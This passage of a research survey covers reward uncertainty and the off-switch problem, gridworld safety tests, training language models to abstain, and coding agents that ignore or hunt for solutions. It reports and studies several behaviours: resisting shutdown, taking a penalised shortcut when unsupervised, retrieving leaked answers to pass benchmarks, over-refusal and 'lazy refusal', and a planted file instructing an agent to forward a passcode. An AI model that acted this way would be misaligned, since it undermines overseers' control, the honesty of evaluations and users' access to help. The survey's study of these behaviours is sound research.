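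For example, suppose a robot thinks three goals are equally likely to be the right one. It gets a reward of 10 for pursuing the right goal and nothing for pursuing a wrong one. If it lets people switch it off, they will pursue the right goal themselves, but less skilfully, and the robot's reward will be 6. Acting on a guess gives it 3.3 on average, so it does better by letting people switch it off. But if it can find out which goal is right by watching people for a while, and this reduces its reward by only 1, it expects to get 9 by staying on. It then has a reason to resist being switched off even before it has learned anything.

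If one of the three goals is right, staying on is also better for the people, who get 9 instead of 6. If the right goal isn't on the list, the robot will settle on whichever listed goal best fits what it sees, and may earn nothing by the true standard while still expecting 9. Astral Codex Ten gives the example of an AI that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favourite colour. It is unsure only about the colour, so its questions won't reveal that nobody wants the paperclips.

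Defenders blame the list of candidate rewards rather than the uncertainty. If the system gives the true reward some initial probability and interprets the evidence correctly, it should become confident of that reward, and then it no longer needs to defer. Critics answer that nobody knows how to write such a list for human values, or how to describe accurately the way people's behaviour reflects those values. They add that the ability to switch a system off was supposed to protect people from errors in either one.

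The objection refutes the idea that uncertainty makes a designer's mistakes harmless, but it is weaker against using uncertainty as a temporary safeguard while a system still has a lot to learn and people can correct the list. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept that their method can't be expected to work unless the prior includes something close to the true reward. Cohen and Hutter's agent also eventually stops asking, and its guarantee depends on a similar assumption about the world.

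### Language models guess what a tile means

Language models are trained on text about lava, so they might fill in what a designer forgot to mention. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* tested this with text versions of the gridworlds. The prompts contained the grid, the agent's identity and the available actions, but no description of the goal, the rewards or the dangers.

The models could identify the letter L as lava, but this wasn't enough to keep them safe. On the lava task, four models averaged between −6.5 and −54.7, against a maximum of about 40. In one run, GPT-5-mini went round the lava and reached the goal. In another, it moved up while directly below a lava tile because it had wrongly concluded that it was lined up with the gap. In the island gridworld, where the danger is water, all four models scored close to the maximum.

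Another gridworld has a tile marked I, which can interrupt the agent and stop it from reaching the goal. The safe response is to accept the interruption instead of disabling it. Qwen3-235B-Thinking got a nearly perfect hidden safety score, which alone would have suggested that it accepted being interrupted, but its reasoning showed that it had mistaken the tile for an object to collect. It walked into the tile and, once stopped, concluded that the object "must have been picked up". A cautious robot in Lavaland would have avoided an unknown tile, but this model assumed it was valuable.

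Reinforcement learning helped smaller models with the lava task, but it didn't fix their behavior in tasks where the written reward left something out. In one of these, a shortcut crosses a tile that designers always want the agent to avoid, but the visible reward penalizes this only when a supervisor is present. A 14-billion-parameter model reached a visible score of about 40 and a hidden score of about 25. When a prompt told a model to question whether the obvious move was best, the model explored more at first but still settled on the shortcut once it had found the higher reward.

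## Language models and questions they cannot answer

Language models often have to choose between guessing and holding back, as they did with the unmarked tile. A question may concern a fact the model never learned or leave out something the answer depends on. Just as the CoinRun agents could hand control to a mentor at a difficult moment, a language model can say "I don't know". Whether it does depends partly on how training scores right answers, wrong answers and abstentions.

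### When abstaining pays

Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer loses *L* points. If the model has a probability *p* of being right, answering earns on average

*p* − (1 − *p*)*L*.

This is above zero when *p* is greater than *L*/(1 + *L*), which is the abstention threshold.

| Penalty *L* | Confidence needed to answer |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0% |
| 1 | 50% |
| 3 | 75% |
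| 9 | 90% |
| 100 | 99% |

At *L* = 0, a guess is never worse than abstaining, and it is better if it has any chance of being right. Reinforcement learning on maths and code commonly uses this reward, with a program that checks the final answer and gives 1 or 0. If abstaining earns *a* points instead of 0, the threshold becomes (*L* + *a*)/(1 + *L*).

The rule assumes that the model can estimate *p* for each question. A model that can't distinguish easy questions from hard ones must rely on its average accuracy. Its best policy is then to answer every question if that average is above the threshold and none if it is below. An abrupt switch from answering everything to answering nothing as the penalty rises therefore suggests that the model has learned how often to refuse without learning which questions it is likely to get wrong.

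### What networks do far from their training data

In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) found that as inputs became less like the training data, for example through added noise or a switch from photographs to sketches, networks' outputs tended to drift towards the best constant guess. This is the output that would give the lowest average training loss if the network had to ignore its input. For a classifier trained on 50 per cent cats, 30 per cent dogs and 20 per cent birds, it is those three probabilities. Researchers had previously expected networks to behave erratically on unfamiliar inputs.

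The drift appeared across eight datasets of images and text. Kang and colleagues traced it to the later layers of the network, where unfamiliar inputs produce weaker signals. The constants that each layer adds then dominate the output, and their combined effect is close to the best single guess for all inputs. They also found exceptions, such as adversarial inputs, which are deliberately altered to fool the network.

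The constant guess depends on the training objective, so designers can make it cautious. Kang and colleagues trained some networks to predict the reward for each possible label, with +1 for the right label, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. With ten equally common labels, the constant prediction for each is 0.1 × 1 − 0.9 × 4 = −3.5. Abstaining has a higher predicted reward, 0, so it becomes the default for unfamiliar inputs.

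Language models have a similar default, but it comes from a narrower set of examples. In *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 on quiz questions. They measured how unfamiliar each question was by how badly the model did on it before fine-tuning. A model struggles to learn the right answers to unfamiliar questions, but it can still reduce its training loss by learning what kind of answer usually goes with them.

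In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned a model on multiple-choice questions. The right answers to familiar questions were spread evenly over A, B, C and D, while those to unfamiliar questions were always B or C. On new unfamiliar questions, the model's predictions approached half B and half C. In another experiment, the researchers labelled unfamiliar trivia questions "I don't know" in the training data, and the model gave that response more often as new questions became less familiar. As a control, they attached the same number of "I don't know" labels to questions at random. The model trained on those labels also abstained, but no more often on unfamiliar questions than on familiar ones.

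Reinforcement learning had the same effect. The model received 2 points for a right answer and lost 3 for a wrong one. It guessed on unfamiliar questions when abstaining also lost 3 points, but abstained when there was no penalty for doing so.

Later work mostly supports the idea that training determines a model's default response to questions it cannot answer. *PhantomBench* (2026) tests models on concepts that don't exist, and finds that their behaviour on these reliably predicts their behaviour on rare real ones. But a default learned in one setting may not carry over to another. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026), which traces abstention to individual fine-tuning examples, cites evidence that fine-tuning for abstention generalises poorly across subjects and models.

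One result seems to conflict with the random-label control. In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 2-billion-parameter model before reinforcement learning, using "I don't know" as the label either for the questions it had got wrong or for a random 30 per cent. The random labels generally worked better. But the model had got so many questions wrong that "I don't know" made up about 60 per cent of the labels in the first version, and Jha and colleagues attribute that version's worse results to this excess. Kang and colleagues used the same number of "I don't know" labels in both versions, so theirs is the cleaner comparison.

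### How reinforcement learning removes refusals

Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, measured how rewarding correct answers affects refusals. They trained four models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on about 40,000 competition maths problems. For comparison, they had another model, o3-mini, rewrite some of the problems to make them unanswerable, for instance by deleting a necessary number. In a manual check, about 87 per cent of the rewritten problems were unanswerable. Every prompt included an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model didn't know the answer.

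After ordinary training, the models almost stopped refusing to answer. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, for example, refused 30 per cent of a set of unanswerable word problems before training and 8 per cent afterwards. Every training problem had an answer, so the models were never rewarded for saying "I don't know".

Shi and colleagues then replaced 10 per cent of the training problems with unanswerable ones and gave a reward of 1 for refusing to answer them. The table shows refusals on the human-written word problems and accuracy on AMC 2023, a set of 40 competition problems where accuracy fell most.

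| Model | Refusals, ordinary training | Refusals, 10% unanswerable | AMC accuracy, ordinary training | AMC accuracy, 10% unanswerable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% | 81% | 55% | 47% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8% | 85% | 57% | 50% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% | 79% | 15% | 12% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% | 4% | 57% | 47% |

On the other maths tests, accuracy mostly fell by 5 points or less. The smallest model needed a mixture with 30 per cent unanswerable problems to refuse reliably.

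After training on maths, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct also refused 99 per cent of a set of unanswerable factual questions, up from 9 per cent with ordinary training. Shi and colleagues take this as evidence that the models learned to reason about the limits of their knowledge. But all the answerable questions in their evaluation were maths problems, so a model that refused every factual question would have scored just as well.

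Other evidence also shows that training for reasoning reduces abstention, though the size of the effect is uncertain. The best-known figure, an average fall of 24 per cent, comes from the AbstentionBench benchmark, but *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) points out that it is based on only two pairs of models. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports the same decline and attributes it partly to models continuing to reason after they have detected that information is missing. Rewarding models for working out efficiently whether a task included all the necessary information improved abstention in four model families, so some of these models had detected the problem and still answered.

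### Penalising wrong answers

The simplest remedy is to make *L* greater than zero, but in one study, models that were told about the penalty still rarely abstained. Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, tested 11 leading models of 2025 on school maths, medical and graduate-level science questions. They allowed the models to abstain and stated a penalty of 1, 5, 25 or 100 points for a wrong answer. The models typically abstained less than 1 per cent of the time, even though more than 10 per cent of their answers were wrong. At a 10 per cent error rate, a penalty of 100 gives an average score of about −9 per question, while a model that never answered would score 0.

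Mohamadi and colleagues then put the penalty into the training reward, a method they call Reinforced Hesitation. They trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on 80,000 logic puzzles about an island where some people always lie and the others always tell the truth. About two-thirds of the puzzles were easy and one-third hard. They repeated the training with six different penalties, keeping the other settings nearly identical.

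| Penalty in training | Threshold | Wrong answers | Abstentions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | about 15% | almost none |
| 1, 2 or 5 | 50–83% | under 2% | roughly 5–10% of easy puzzles, 60–95% of hard ones |
| 10 | 91% | under 1% | about 10% of easy puzzles, over 95% of hard ones |
| 20 | 95% | none | everything |

The trade-off was less severe in the test on competition maths, which used a different model with 4 billion parameters. Raising the penalty from 0 to 10 cut wrong answers from 11.4 to 2.75 per cent and raised abstention from nearly zero to 34 per cent.

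The model sometimes abstained on puzzles it could solve. When trained with a penalty of 1, it solved 77.5 per cent of the puzzles on its first attempt and abstained on 19.5 per cent. When the researchers asked again after each abstention, up to 64 attempts in all, it solved 92.5 per cent. It may have abstained when one line of reasoning failed, even though another could have succeeded.

A penalty can also fail to teach a model to abstain if the model never abstains during training. The usual algorithm samples several responses to each question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. Jha and colleagues' 2-billion-parameter model abstained on only 0.03 per cent of open-ended maths problems before training, so there were almost no abstentions to reinforce. After reinforcement learning, it never abstained. When the researchers fine-tuned it on some "I don't know" answers before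 reinforcement learning, abstention rose to 39 per cent. Wrong answers fell from 54 to 26 per cent, but correct answers also fell, from 46 to 35 per cent.

### Penalising needless abstention

Rewarding refusals creates the opposite risk. *Abstain-R1* (Liang, Zhai and Kang, 2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model on about 70 per cent answerable and 30 per cent unanswerable questions. For an unanswerable question, the model received 0.3 for abstaining and another 0.7 if it correctly explained what was missing. For an answerable question, it received 1 for the right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and the researchers varied the penalty for abstaining.

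| Training | Correct, answerable questions | Needless abstentions | Refusals, unanswerable questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 48.8% | 18.8% | 9.4% |
| No penalty for needless abstention | 46.1% | 36.2% | 82.4% |
| Penalty of 0.5 | 57.1% | 22.8% | 63.9% |
| Penalty of 1 | 57.2% | 20.4% | 68.1% |
| No unanswerable questions in training | 67.5% | 0.5% | 4.4% |

The model abstains too often when needless abstention carries no penalty, because abstaining can earn more on average than answering, even when the question is probably answerable. Suppose the model assigns a 30 per cent probability to a question being unanswerable, and would correctly explain what is missing if it were. If the question is answerable, the model has a 30 per cent chance of getting it right. Answering then earns 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 on average, while abstaining earns 0.30. With a penalty of 1 for needless abstention,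 abstaining earns 0.30 − 0.70 = −0.40, so answering is better.

Unlike Reinforced Hesitation, Abstain-R1 trains a model to detect gaps in a question but not to abstain when it lacks the knowledge to answer. If the model is sure that a question has an answer, the reward favours a guess even when the chance of being right is tiny, because a wrong answer loses no reward.

Agents that search for information have a further reason to refuse too often, because refusing is much easier than carrying out a long search. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) calls this "lazy refusal". It proposes giving a larger reward for refusing questions that the model rarely gets right, and reducing that reward when the share of refusals in a batch is higher than expected.

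### Recognition or a rate of refusal

In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) report the clearest case of a model learning only how often to answer. Their 1.5-billion-parameter model got 70.1 per cent of school maths problems right when it answered. If it couldn't tell which problems it would get right, it should switch from answering everything to answering nothing when the penalty for a wrong answer reaches 0.701/0.299, or about 2.34. They trained it with penalties above and below that value.

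| Penalty in training | Threshold | Abstentions after training |
|---|---|---|
| 0.59 | 37% | 1–3% |
| 1.87 | 65% | 3% |
| 2.93 | 75% | 6% |
| 9.4 | 90% | 99% or more |

At the highest penalty, the model abstained even on all the problems it had solved in eight out of eight attempts before training. It would almost certainly have received a higher reward for answering them than for abstaining. Learning to abstain on one problem makes a model more likely to abstain on others, and once it stops answering, training has no correct answers left to reinforce.

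With a penalty of 2.93, the model kept answering because its accuracy rose past 75 per cent early in training. It showed a little recognition of the problems it was less likely to solve, abstaining on 11 per cent of those it had solved at most five times out of eight and on 1 per cent of the rest.

The logic puzzles gave a better result. Without a penalty, the model solved about 84 per cent of them, which is below the 91 per cent threshold for a penalty of 10, so a model relying only on its overall success rate would have abstained on every puzzle. Around step 80 of training it nearly did, abstaining on 97 per cent of the easy puzzles. By step 300 it had learned to tell easy puzzles from hard ones, abstaining on about 10 per cent of the easy ones and still on more than 95 per cent of the hard ones. With a penalty of 20, it never learned to make this distinction.

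In Jha and colleagues' test on medical questions, abstention seemed to depend on both a model's average accuracy and the difficulty of the question. With a threshold of 50 per cent, their 2-billion-parameter model abstained on 78 per cent of questions and their 4-billion-parameter model on 16 per cent. Before training, the smaller model had been right 47 per cent of the time and the larger one 67 per cent, so average accuracy alone would predict the difference in abstention. But the smaller model was right on about 70 per cent of the questions it still answered, which suggests that these included more of the easier ones. The test had only about 100 questions.

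Models have more trouble adjusting to a penalty that changes from one prompt to the next. Mohamadi and colleagues trained a single maths model on prompts that stated varying penalties. Raising the stated penalty from 0 to 10 changed the model's abstention rate by only 8 percentage points, whereas the rates of separately trained models differed by 34 points.

*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues, 2026) found an even weaker response in a 14-billion-parameter model trained on trivia. Raising the required confidence from 65 to 85 per cent reduced the share of questions the model answered by 2.0 percentage points. The share fell by 2.2 points in a version trained with a reward that ignored the stated requirement, so including the requirement in the reward had not taught the model to follow it. The benefits of the paper's changes to the reward also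 varied between random seeds.

A separate selector worked better. They left the original model unchanged and trained a copy to judge whether each of its answers was correct, releasing only those that met the required confidence. Compared with a filter based on the original model's own confidence, the selector raised the share of trivia questions answered from 20 to 31 per cent and cut errors among those answers from 23 to 14.5 per cent. The question and the proposed answer therefore contained usable evidence of when the model was likely to be wrong. On a second set of questions, however, the system scored slightly below zero, which is worse than if it had never answered.

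A model can also keep information that its answers no longer reflect. In another experiment, Bottman and Oblomkov trained a model to claim that false conclusions followed from a set of logical rules. A simple decoder, fitted to the model's internal activity before that training, could still recover the correct answers afterward.

### Do benchmarks keep models guessing?

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) traces confident falsehoods to two stages of training. In the first stage, a model learns to reproduce the patterns in a large body of text. Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern, so the model can't work out the ones it has barely seen. The paper's theory predicts that if 20 per cent of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the model will get at least about 20 per cent of birthdays wrong at this stage.

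Later training could teach the model to say "I don't know", but Kalai and colleagues argue that common benchmarks discourage this. Of the ten influential benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for that answer and the tenth gave at most partial credit. A model that always guesses will therefore rank above an otherwise identical one that abstains when unsure. They argue that adding a few specialised hallucination tests won't change this as long as developers compete on the main benchmarks. They propose stating a confidence threshold *t* in each question, with a penalty of *t*/(1 − *t*) for a wrong answer.

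The mathematics of the incentive is sound, but the claim about its influence is harder to establish. Kalai and colleagues argue for what developers will do, but they don't test whether different scoring leads to different models. Developers can penalise wrong answers in training regardless of what public benchmarks measure. A defender of the claim could reply that this has a drawback, since the three models that learned to refuse in Shi and colleagues' study lost 3 to 8 points on the AMC problems.

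Another objection to the proposal is that the leading models of 2025 ignored stated penalties. But a benchmark that scored them by those penalties would expose the failure and give developers a reason to fix it. Still, the weak results from training with varying penalties suggest that changing the scoring won't be enough.

Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that their three outcomes leave out a lot, including how serious an error is and the option of hedging or asking a question. According to *The Missing "I Don't Know"*, the literature uses "abstention" for four different abilities, and the paper's proposed reform would score only one of them. The distinction matters because a reward for noticing flawed questions can still encourage guessing on sound ones, as the contrast between Abstain-R1 and Reinforced Hesitation shows.

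### The models of late 2026

At least one prominent benchmark now penalises guessing. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), written for the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, contains 6,000 factual questions on 42 topics. The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so *L* is 1 and the threshold is one half. In November 2025, Artificial Analysis (2025) reported that the best models scored only slightly above zero.

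Scores have since risen a great deal. The first two rows below come from Artificial Analysis' earlier results on the original questions. The third comes from its *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), a revision that removed questions most models had mastered. The last two columns can be calculated from the first two.

| Model | Right | Net score | Wrong | Share of questions not answered correctly where it gave a wrong answer |
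|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 57% | 20 | about 37% | about 86% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 67% | 43 | about 24% | about 73% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | 67 | about 12% | about 57% |

Fable 5.2 has the highest net score, but when it doesn't have the right answer, it gives a wrong one more often than it declines to answer. This may be reasonable under the benchmark's scoring rule, because about 87 per cent of its answers are right, well above the 50 per cent needed on average for answering to score better than declining. With a penalty of 9 for each wrong answer, the same answers would score 79 − 9 × 12 = −29, and the model would score higher by declining every question unless it became much more selective.

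OpenAI's own figures also show a large improvement. Fortune (2026) reported that the launch post for GPT-6 Astra first listed hallucination rates of 4.2 per cent for that model and 12.2 per cent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Within hours, OpenAI changed the figures to 2 and 9.4 per cent, describing its changes to the post as fixes.

Two versions of Google's Gemini 4 have the lowest hallucination rate (the table's last column) on AA-Omniscience v1.1. Their rate is 4 per cent, which means they almost always decline to answer when they lack the right answer. But LFM3-1.7B, which has only 1.7 billion parameters, has the next-lowest rate, at 8 per cent, and a model with about 1 billion parameters had the lowest rate on the original questions, at 1 per cent. A model that can answer very few questions correctly can still get a low rate by refusing nearly every question, so the rate is informative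 only alongside the number of questions the model gets right.

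## Coding agents that find the answer and do not use it

A coding agent is a language model connected to a computer by a program, called a scaffold, that runs the model's commands and returns their output. That output can include useful information that wasn't in the prompt and that the model wasn't looking for. In *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026) left the complete answer to each task where the agent would come across it, to test whether agents use such information.

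### Planting the answer

The researchers used three benchmarks. Terminal-Bench has command-line jobs such as processing files, SWE-Bench Verified has real bugs in public software, and AppWorld has everyday chores in simulated apps, such as messaging a contact. In the first two, they put a file called solution.sh in the agent's working folder. In AppWorld, they added a command to the help page with the description "returns the complete solution to this task".

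Each agent tried each task ten times. A run counted as a discovery if the solution's name appeared in a command's output, and as a use if the agent then issued any command that named the solution, even just to read it. The table gives the percentage of runs with a discovery, then the percentage with a use.

| Model | Terminal-Bench | SWE-Bench Verified | AppWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 81.2 / 37.1 | 98.2 / 17.4 | 97.5 / 0.5 |
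| GLM-4.7 | 78.6 / 49.9 | 53.4 / 5.9 | 100.0 / 0.3 |
| Command A Reasoning, fine-tuned on terminal tasks | 79.7 / 50.3 | 93.9 / 14.8 | 90.8 / 6.3 |

Agents nearly always found the planted solutions on AppWorld because the instructions told them to open the help page first. In one run, gpt-oss-120b listed the available apps, including "solution", and then went straight to the phone's contacts. The planted solutions raised the model's success rate by 11.4 percentage points on Terminal-Bench, 2.6 on AppWorld and 1.0 on SWE-Bench.

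An agent trying only to pass the tests should have opened the file. Without planted solutions, gpt-oss-120b solved 44.5 per cent of the Terminal-Bench tasks. Even if it had thought there was only one chance in ten that solution.sh contained the answer, opening the file would have raised its chance of success by about 5 points. Doing so would have taken only one extra command in a run of roughly 26 turns.

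Engländer and colleagues call the missing ability environmental curiosity, meaning that an agent recognises and investigates unexpected but relevant observations. They measure it by what the agent does, so an agent can show it without the kind of curiosity reward some game-playing agents receive.

### What changed how often agents looked

More reasoning increased the use of discovered solutions on two of the benchmarks. On Terminal-Bench, gpt-oss-120b used 18 per cent of the solutions it discovered at low reasoning effort, 37 per cent at medium and 46 per cent at high. On SWE-Bench, the share of runs in which it used the solution rose from 0.8 to 17.4 per cent, partly because it also discovered more solutions. On AppWorld, use stayed near zero at every effort level.

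Reasoning may not help agents detect every kind of surprise. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026) examined 1,920 trials in which agents used tools that could fail. Models trained for reasoning detected the faults less often than their non-reasoning counterparts, although they took more actions. That study compared different versions of a model, whereas Engländer and colleagues varied the reasoning effort of a single model.

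Prompting agents to explore also helped. On Terminal-Bench, gpt-oss-120b used the solution in 23 per cent of runs with a basic prompt, 29 per cent when told to explore first, and 37 per cent when told to investigate every file it discovered. The last prompt also gave the best success rate on the original tasks, 44.5 per cent compared with 40.0. The Terminal-Bench results in the table above come from this prompt, so agents explicitly told to look at every file still did not open the solution in about 50 to 63 per cent of their runs, which is a failure to follow instructions as well as a lack of curiosity.

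Engländer and colleagues compared agents that had only a command line with agents that also had a file editor. On SWE-Bench, with a scaffold called SWE-agent, removing the editor raised gpt-oss-120b's use of the solution from 8.4 to 16.0 per cent but lowered its success on the original tasks from 50.8 to 5.8 per cent. The paper's claim that the settings that maximise curiosity also give the best performance therefore holds for prompts but not for tools.

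To test the effect of training data, the researchers fine-tuned one copy of Command A Reasoning on varied terminal tasks and another on AppWorld's own training tasks. The table shows their results on AppWorld with the solution planted, averaged over three training runs.

| Result on AppWorld | Varied terminal tasks | AppWorld tasks only |
|---|---|---|
| Success on the first try | 34.5% | 44.2% |
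| Success at least once in ten tries | 69.0% | 66.7% |
| Used the solution on the first try | 6.3% | 3.7% |
| Used the solution at least once in ten tries | 41.5% | 26.9% |

Narrow training improved the agent's first try, but each further try added less, which suggests that the agent kept repeating a similar approach. The difference in success over ten tries is small, though, and the results of individual training runs overlap. Training on the test domain doesn't always reduce curiosity. On SWE-Bench, a copy trained on similar software tasks used the solution in 21.5 per cent of runs, compared with 14.8 per cent for the copy trained on terminal tasks.

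Engländer and colleagues suggest that agents learn to fetch what they expect because tool outputs in training nearly always fit the agent's plan. Their choice of training examples may have strengthened this habit. They had gpt-oss-120b attempt each training task five times and kept only the shortest success, which would tend to discard runs where the agent stopped to look at something else. They also tried three ways of training agents to notice the unexpected, including removing files partway through a task and putting them back, but none increased use of the solution.

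### Failing to notice, or refusing to cheat?

Engländer and colleagues checked whether agents left solutions unused because using them looked like cheating or because the agents suspected a trap. They had GLM-4.7 classify what agents wrote in the three turns after finding each solution they didn't use. It found no case of an agent suspecting a trap. Agents stated a preference for their own approach in at most 4.9 per cent of cases on any benchmark. On SWE-Bench, the agents' reasoning never mentioned at least 96 per cent of the unused solutions. This is good evidence about the reasons agents wrote down, but a model's written reasoning can leave out things that affect its choice.

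The file names provide more direct evidence that agents were not avoiding files because they were labelled as answers. Such avoidance should have made them readier to open a file with an ordinary name, but on Terminal-Bench, gpt-oss-120b used README.md in 37.5 per cent of runs and solution.sh in 37.1 per cent. On SWE-Bench, a file name containing an instruction to read the file first didn't help either.

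Other results separate the explanations less clearly. When the prompt told gpt-oss-120b to find and run solution.sh, it did so in 95 per cent of runs and solved 82 per cent of the tasks. This shows that it could use the file, but the instruction also gave it permission. A more neutral reminder, which asked the model when it found the file whether anything it had observed might be relevant, raised use from 37 to 53 per cent, which suggests inattention. The researchers also argue that agents avoiding the file on purpose wouldn't use it more when they reasoned more, but extra reasoning could just as well persuade a wary agent that the file is safe to use.

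The instructions may also have influenced the agents. They told agents to complete each task "all by yourself" without asking the user for help. The phrase was about asking questions, but an agent might have read it as a reason not to use a ready-made answer.

An experiment could separate the three explanations by changing one thing at a time, without mentioning the planted file. Each explanation predicts a different pattern of use:

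| Change | If agents don't notice | If they think it is cheating | If they suspect a trap |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user allows ready-made answers | Little change | Rises | Little change |
| The user vouches for everything in the folder | Little change | Little change | Rises |
| The file has a useful fact, not the answer | Little change | Rises | Little change |
| A reminder to review recent output | Rises | Little change | Little change |

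Asking the agent after each run which files it had come across, and why it had left any unopened, would provide a further check.

### Newer models that search for the answer

The models in these experiments were much less capable than the best of 2026. Tests show that many newer models have little reluctance to use an existing answer. In *Shortcutting the Fix*, Ludwig, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) studied three recent open models on two sets of software tasks based on public code. Under ordinary instructions, the models tried to get an existing fix from the internet, the project's records or memory in 55 to 91 per cent of runs. The rate fell to between 1 and 14 per cent when the instructions told them to work out their own solution.

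Claude Opus 4.8, the strongest model in two other studies, behaved very differently in each. Jain (2026), in *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, reports that 63 per cent of its successes on the SWE-bench Pro benchmark came from retrieving the known fix. Blocking access to the fixes lowered its score from 87.1 to 73.0 per cent, but lowered the older Opus 4.6's score by less than one point. Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, gave nine models 20 hard tasks in a sealed environment with no answer to find. Eight of them searched for one anyway, mostly on the hardest tasks, but Opus 4.8 did not.

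Lack of opportunity can't fully explain that difference, because Gui counted failed attempts and the other models made many of them. The instructions may have mattered, since Jain saw more attempts when the prompt told models to keep working without stopping. Gui believes models learned to search for answers during reinforcement learning in environments that leaked the answers. That would explain why they keep searching where there is nothing to find, but Gui didn't train any models to test this explanation.

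An agent that searches for answers can still overlook one it comes across by chance. The agents that Gui studied usually began with an honest attempt and searched when it stalled, so they had already decided what to look for. An agent that runs into solution.sh has to recognise that a file it wasn't looking for is useful. One newer model still seems weak at this. *AgentPerturb* (2026) examined 30 runs in which DeepSeek-V4-Flash failed after the researchers altered its instructions, context or tool results. In 27 of them, the model never remarked that anything might be wrong. But because the sample contained only failed runs, it would include few cases where the model noticed the problem and recovered.

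Newer agents do sometimes investigate. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, reported that agents had found a solution accidentally left in a configuration file. In *APEX-Harm* (2026), a file contained instructions for Claude Sonnet 5 to run a helper program that would supposedly compute the result. The model read the program first, saw that it would forward an email containing a one-time passcode, and worked from the spreadsheet instead. Newer models may therefore plausibly leave an answer unused because they suspect a trap, although this suspicion didn't appear in the older models' reasoning. None of these studies repeats the planted-solution test on the strongest models.

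### Do language-model agents investigate or only sample?

Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues argue in *Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (2026) that current language-model agents don't explore curiously. A model's weights stay fixed while it works, so the same function always turns its context into probabilities for the next word. Common ways of making an agent "explore", such as more random sampling or a search over many attempts, change how the agent uses those probabilities but don't improve a model of the environment. One result from Engländer and colleagues fits this argument. They found that changing the randomness of gpt-oss-120b's sampling made almost no difference to how often it used the solution.

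Amayuelas and colleagues set out five conditions for curiosity:

1. The agent predicts how its environment will respond to its actions.
2. Its predictions improve during the task because of what it observes.
3. It chooses actions partly because it expects them to improve its predictions.
4. The improvement lasts after the observations have left the model's context, the limited text it can take into account at once.
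5. The agent chooses for itself what to investigate.

The first four define a curious agent on a given task, and the fifth applies only to open-ended work. For example, an agent studying a new material could generate many hypotheses and test them in any order. A curious agent would predict the result of each possible experiment under each hypothesis, run the experiment it expects to learn the most from, and use the result in later steps.

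The main reply is that in-context adaptation already does much of this. As observations accumulate in its context, a model's predictions can improve much as if it were updating beliefs by Bayes' rule. Amayuelas and colleagues accept that this can meet the first two conditions, but argue that it doesn't by itself make the agent choose actions in order to learn from them, and that the improvement is lost once the context is gone.

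That answer depends on what counts as acting to learn. The transformers trained on outcome reward in the tool game chose queries that would make later queries more useful, even though their weights were fixed, but they did so to earn reward. Amayuelas and colleagues propose testing the third condition by having an agent choose between actions of similar value for the task. A curious agent should prefer the more informative action. An agent that gathers information only when it helps with the task would fail this test, however well it planned. So the dispute is partly about whether curiosity means wanting information for its own sake.

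Fixed weights don't rule out curiosity, even by the paper's own criteria. Amayuelas and colleagues credit WorldLLM with meeting the first four conditions without changing any weights. It keeps written hypotheses about its environment, revises them after each observation, and chooses actions using its prediction errors. They also accept that when the relevant computation happens inside a model, the right conclusion is that curiosity "has not been demonstrated". Applied to ordinary language-model agents, that conclusion is weaker than their claim that such agents don't explore curiously.

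*Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?* shows when in-context adaptation could supply the missing motive. The method rewards an agent for each observation by how much that observation improves a fixed model's predictions of everything that follows. The paper proves that this reward can closely approximate information gain when each result depends only on the chosen action and the unknown rules, as in a series of separate experiments. The approximation fails in general when the state of the world carries over between steps. For example, seeing a ball helps a model predict where the ball will be a moment later, so the agent earns a reward even if it has learned nothing about how balls move.

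### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 tests how well agents learn about something new, using 135 handmade games whose rules, controls and goals players have to work out by playing. People can solve all of the games, but every leading model scored below 1 per cent when the benchmark launched in 2026, according to Buntz's (2026) article on GPT-6 Astra in *Research & Development World*.

ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, from May 2026, describes how two of the early models failed. They often identified what a button did without working out how it helped. They also mistook new games for familiar ones, including Tetris, Frogger and CoinRun. In one game, Opus 4.7 finished the first level with a wrong theory that a click teleported its character. It kept that theory on the second level, which required pushing objects into matching shapes, and never recovered.

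Six months later, the best models had nearly perfect scores, according to ARC Prize's *Results*.

| Model | Date in 2026 | ARC-AGI-3 score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | May | 0.43% |
| GPT-5.6 | July | 7.78% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.16% |
| GPT-6 | September | 99.95% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 97.72% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | November | 99.09% |
| GPT-6.2 | November | 100.00% |

Many smaller models remain far behind. Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 2.82 per cent in October, and Inkling 2 Small scored 2.55 per cent in November.

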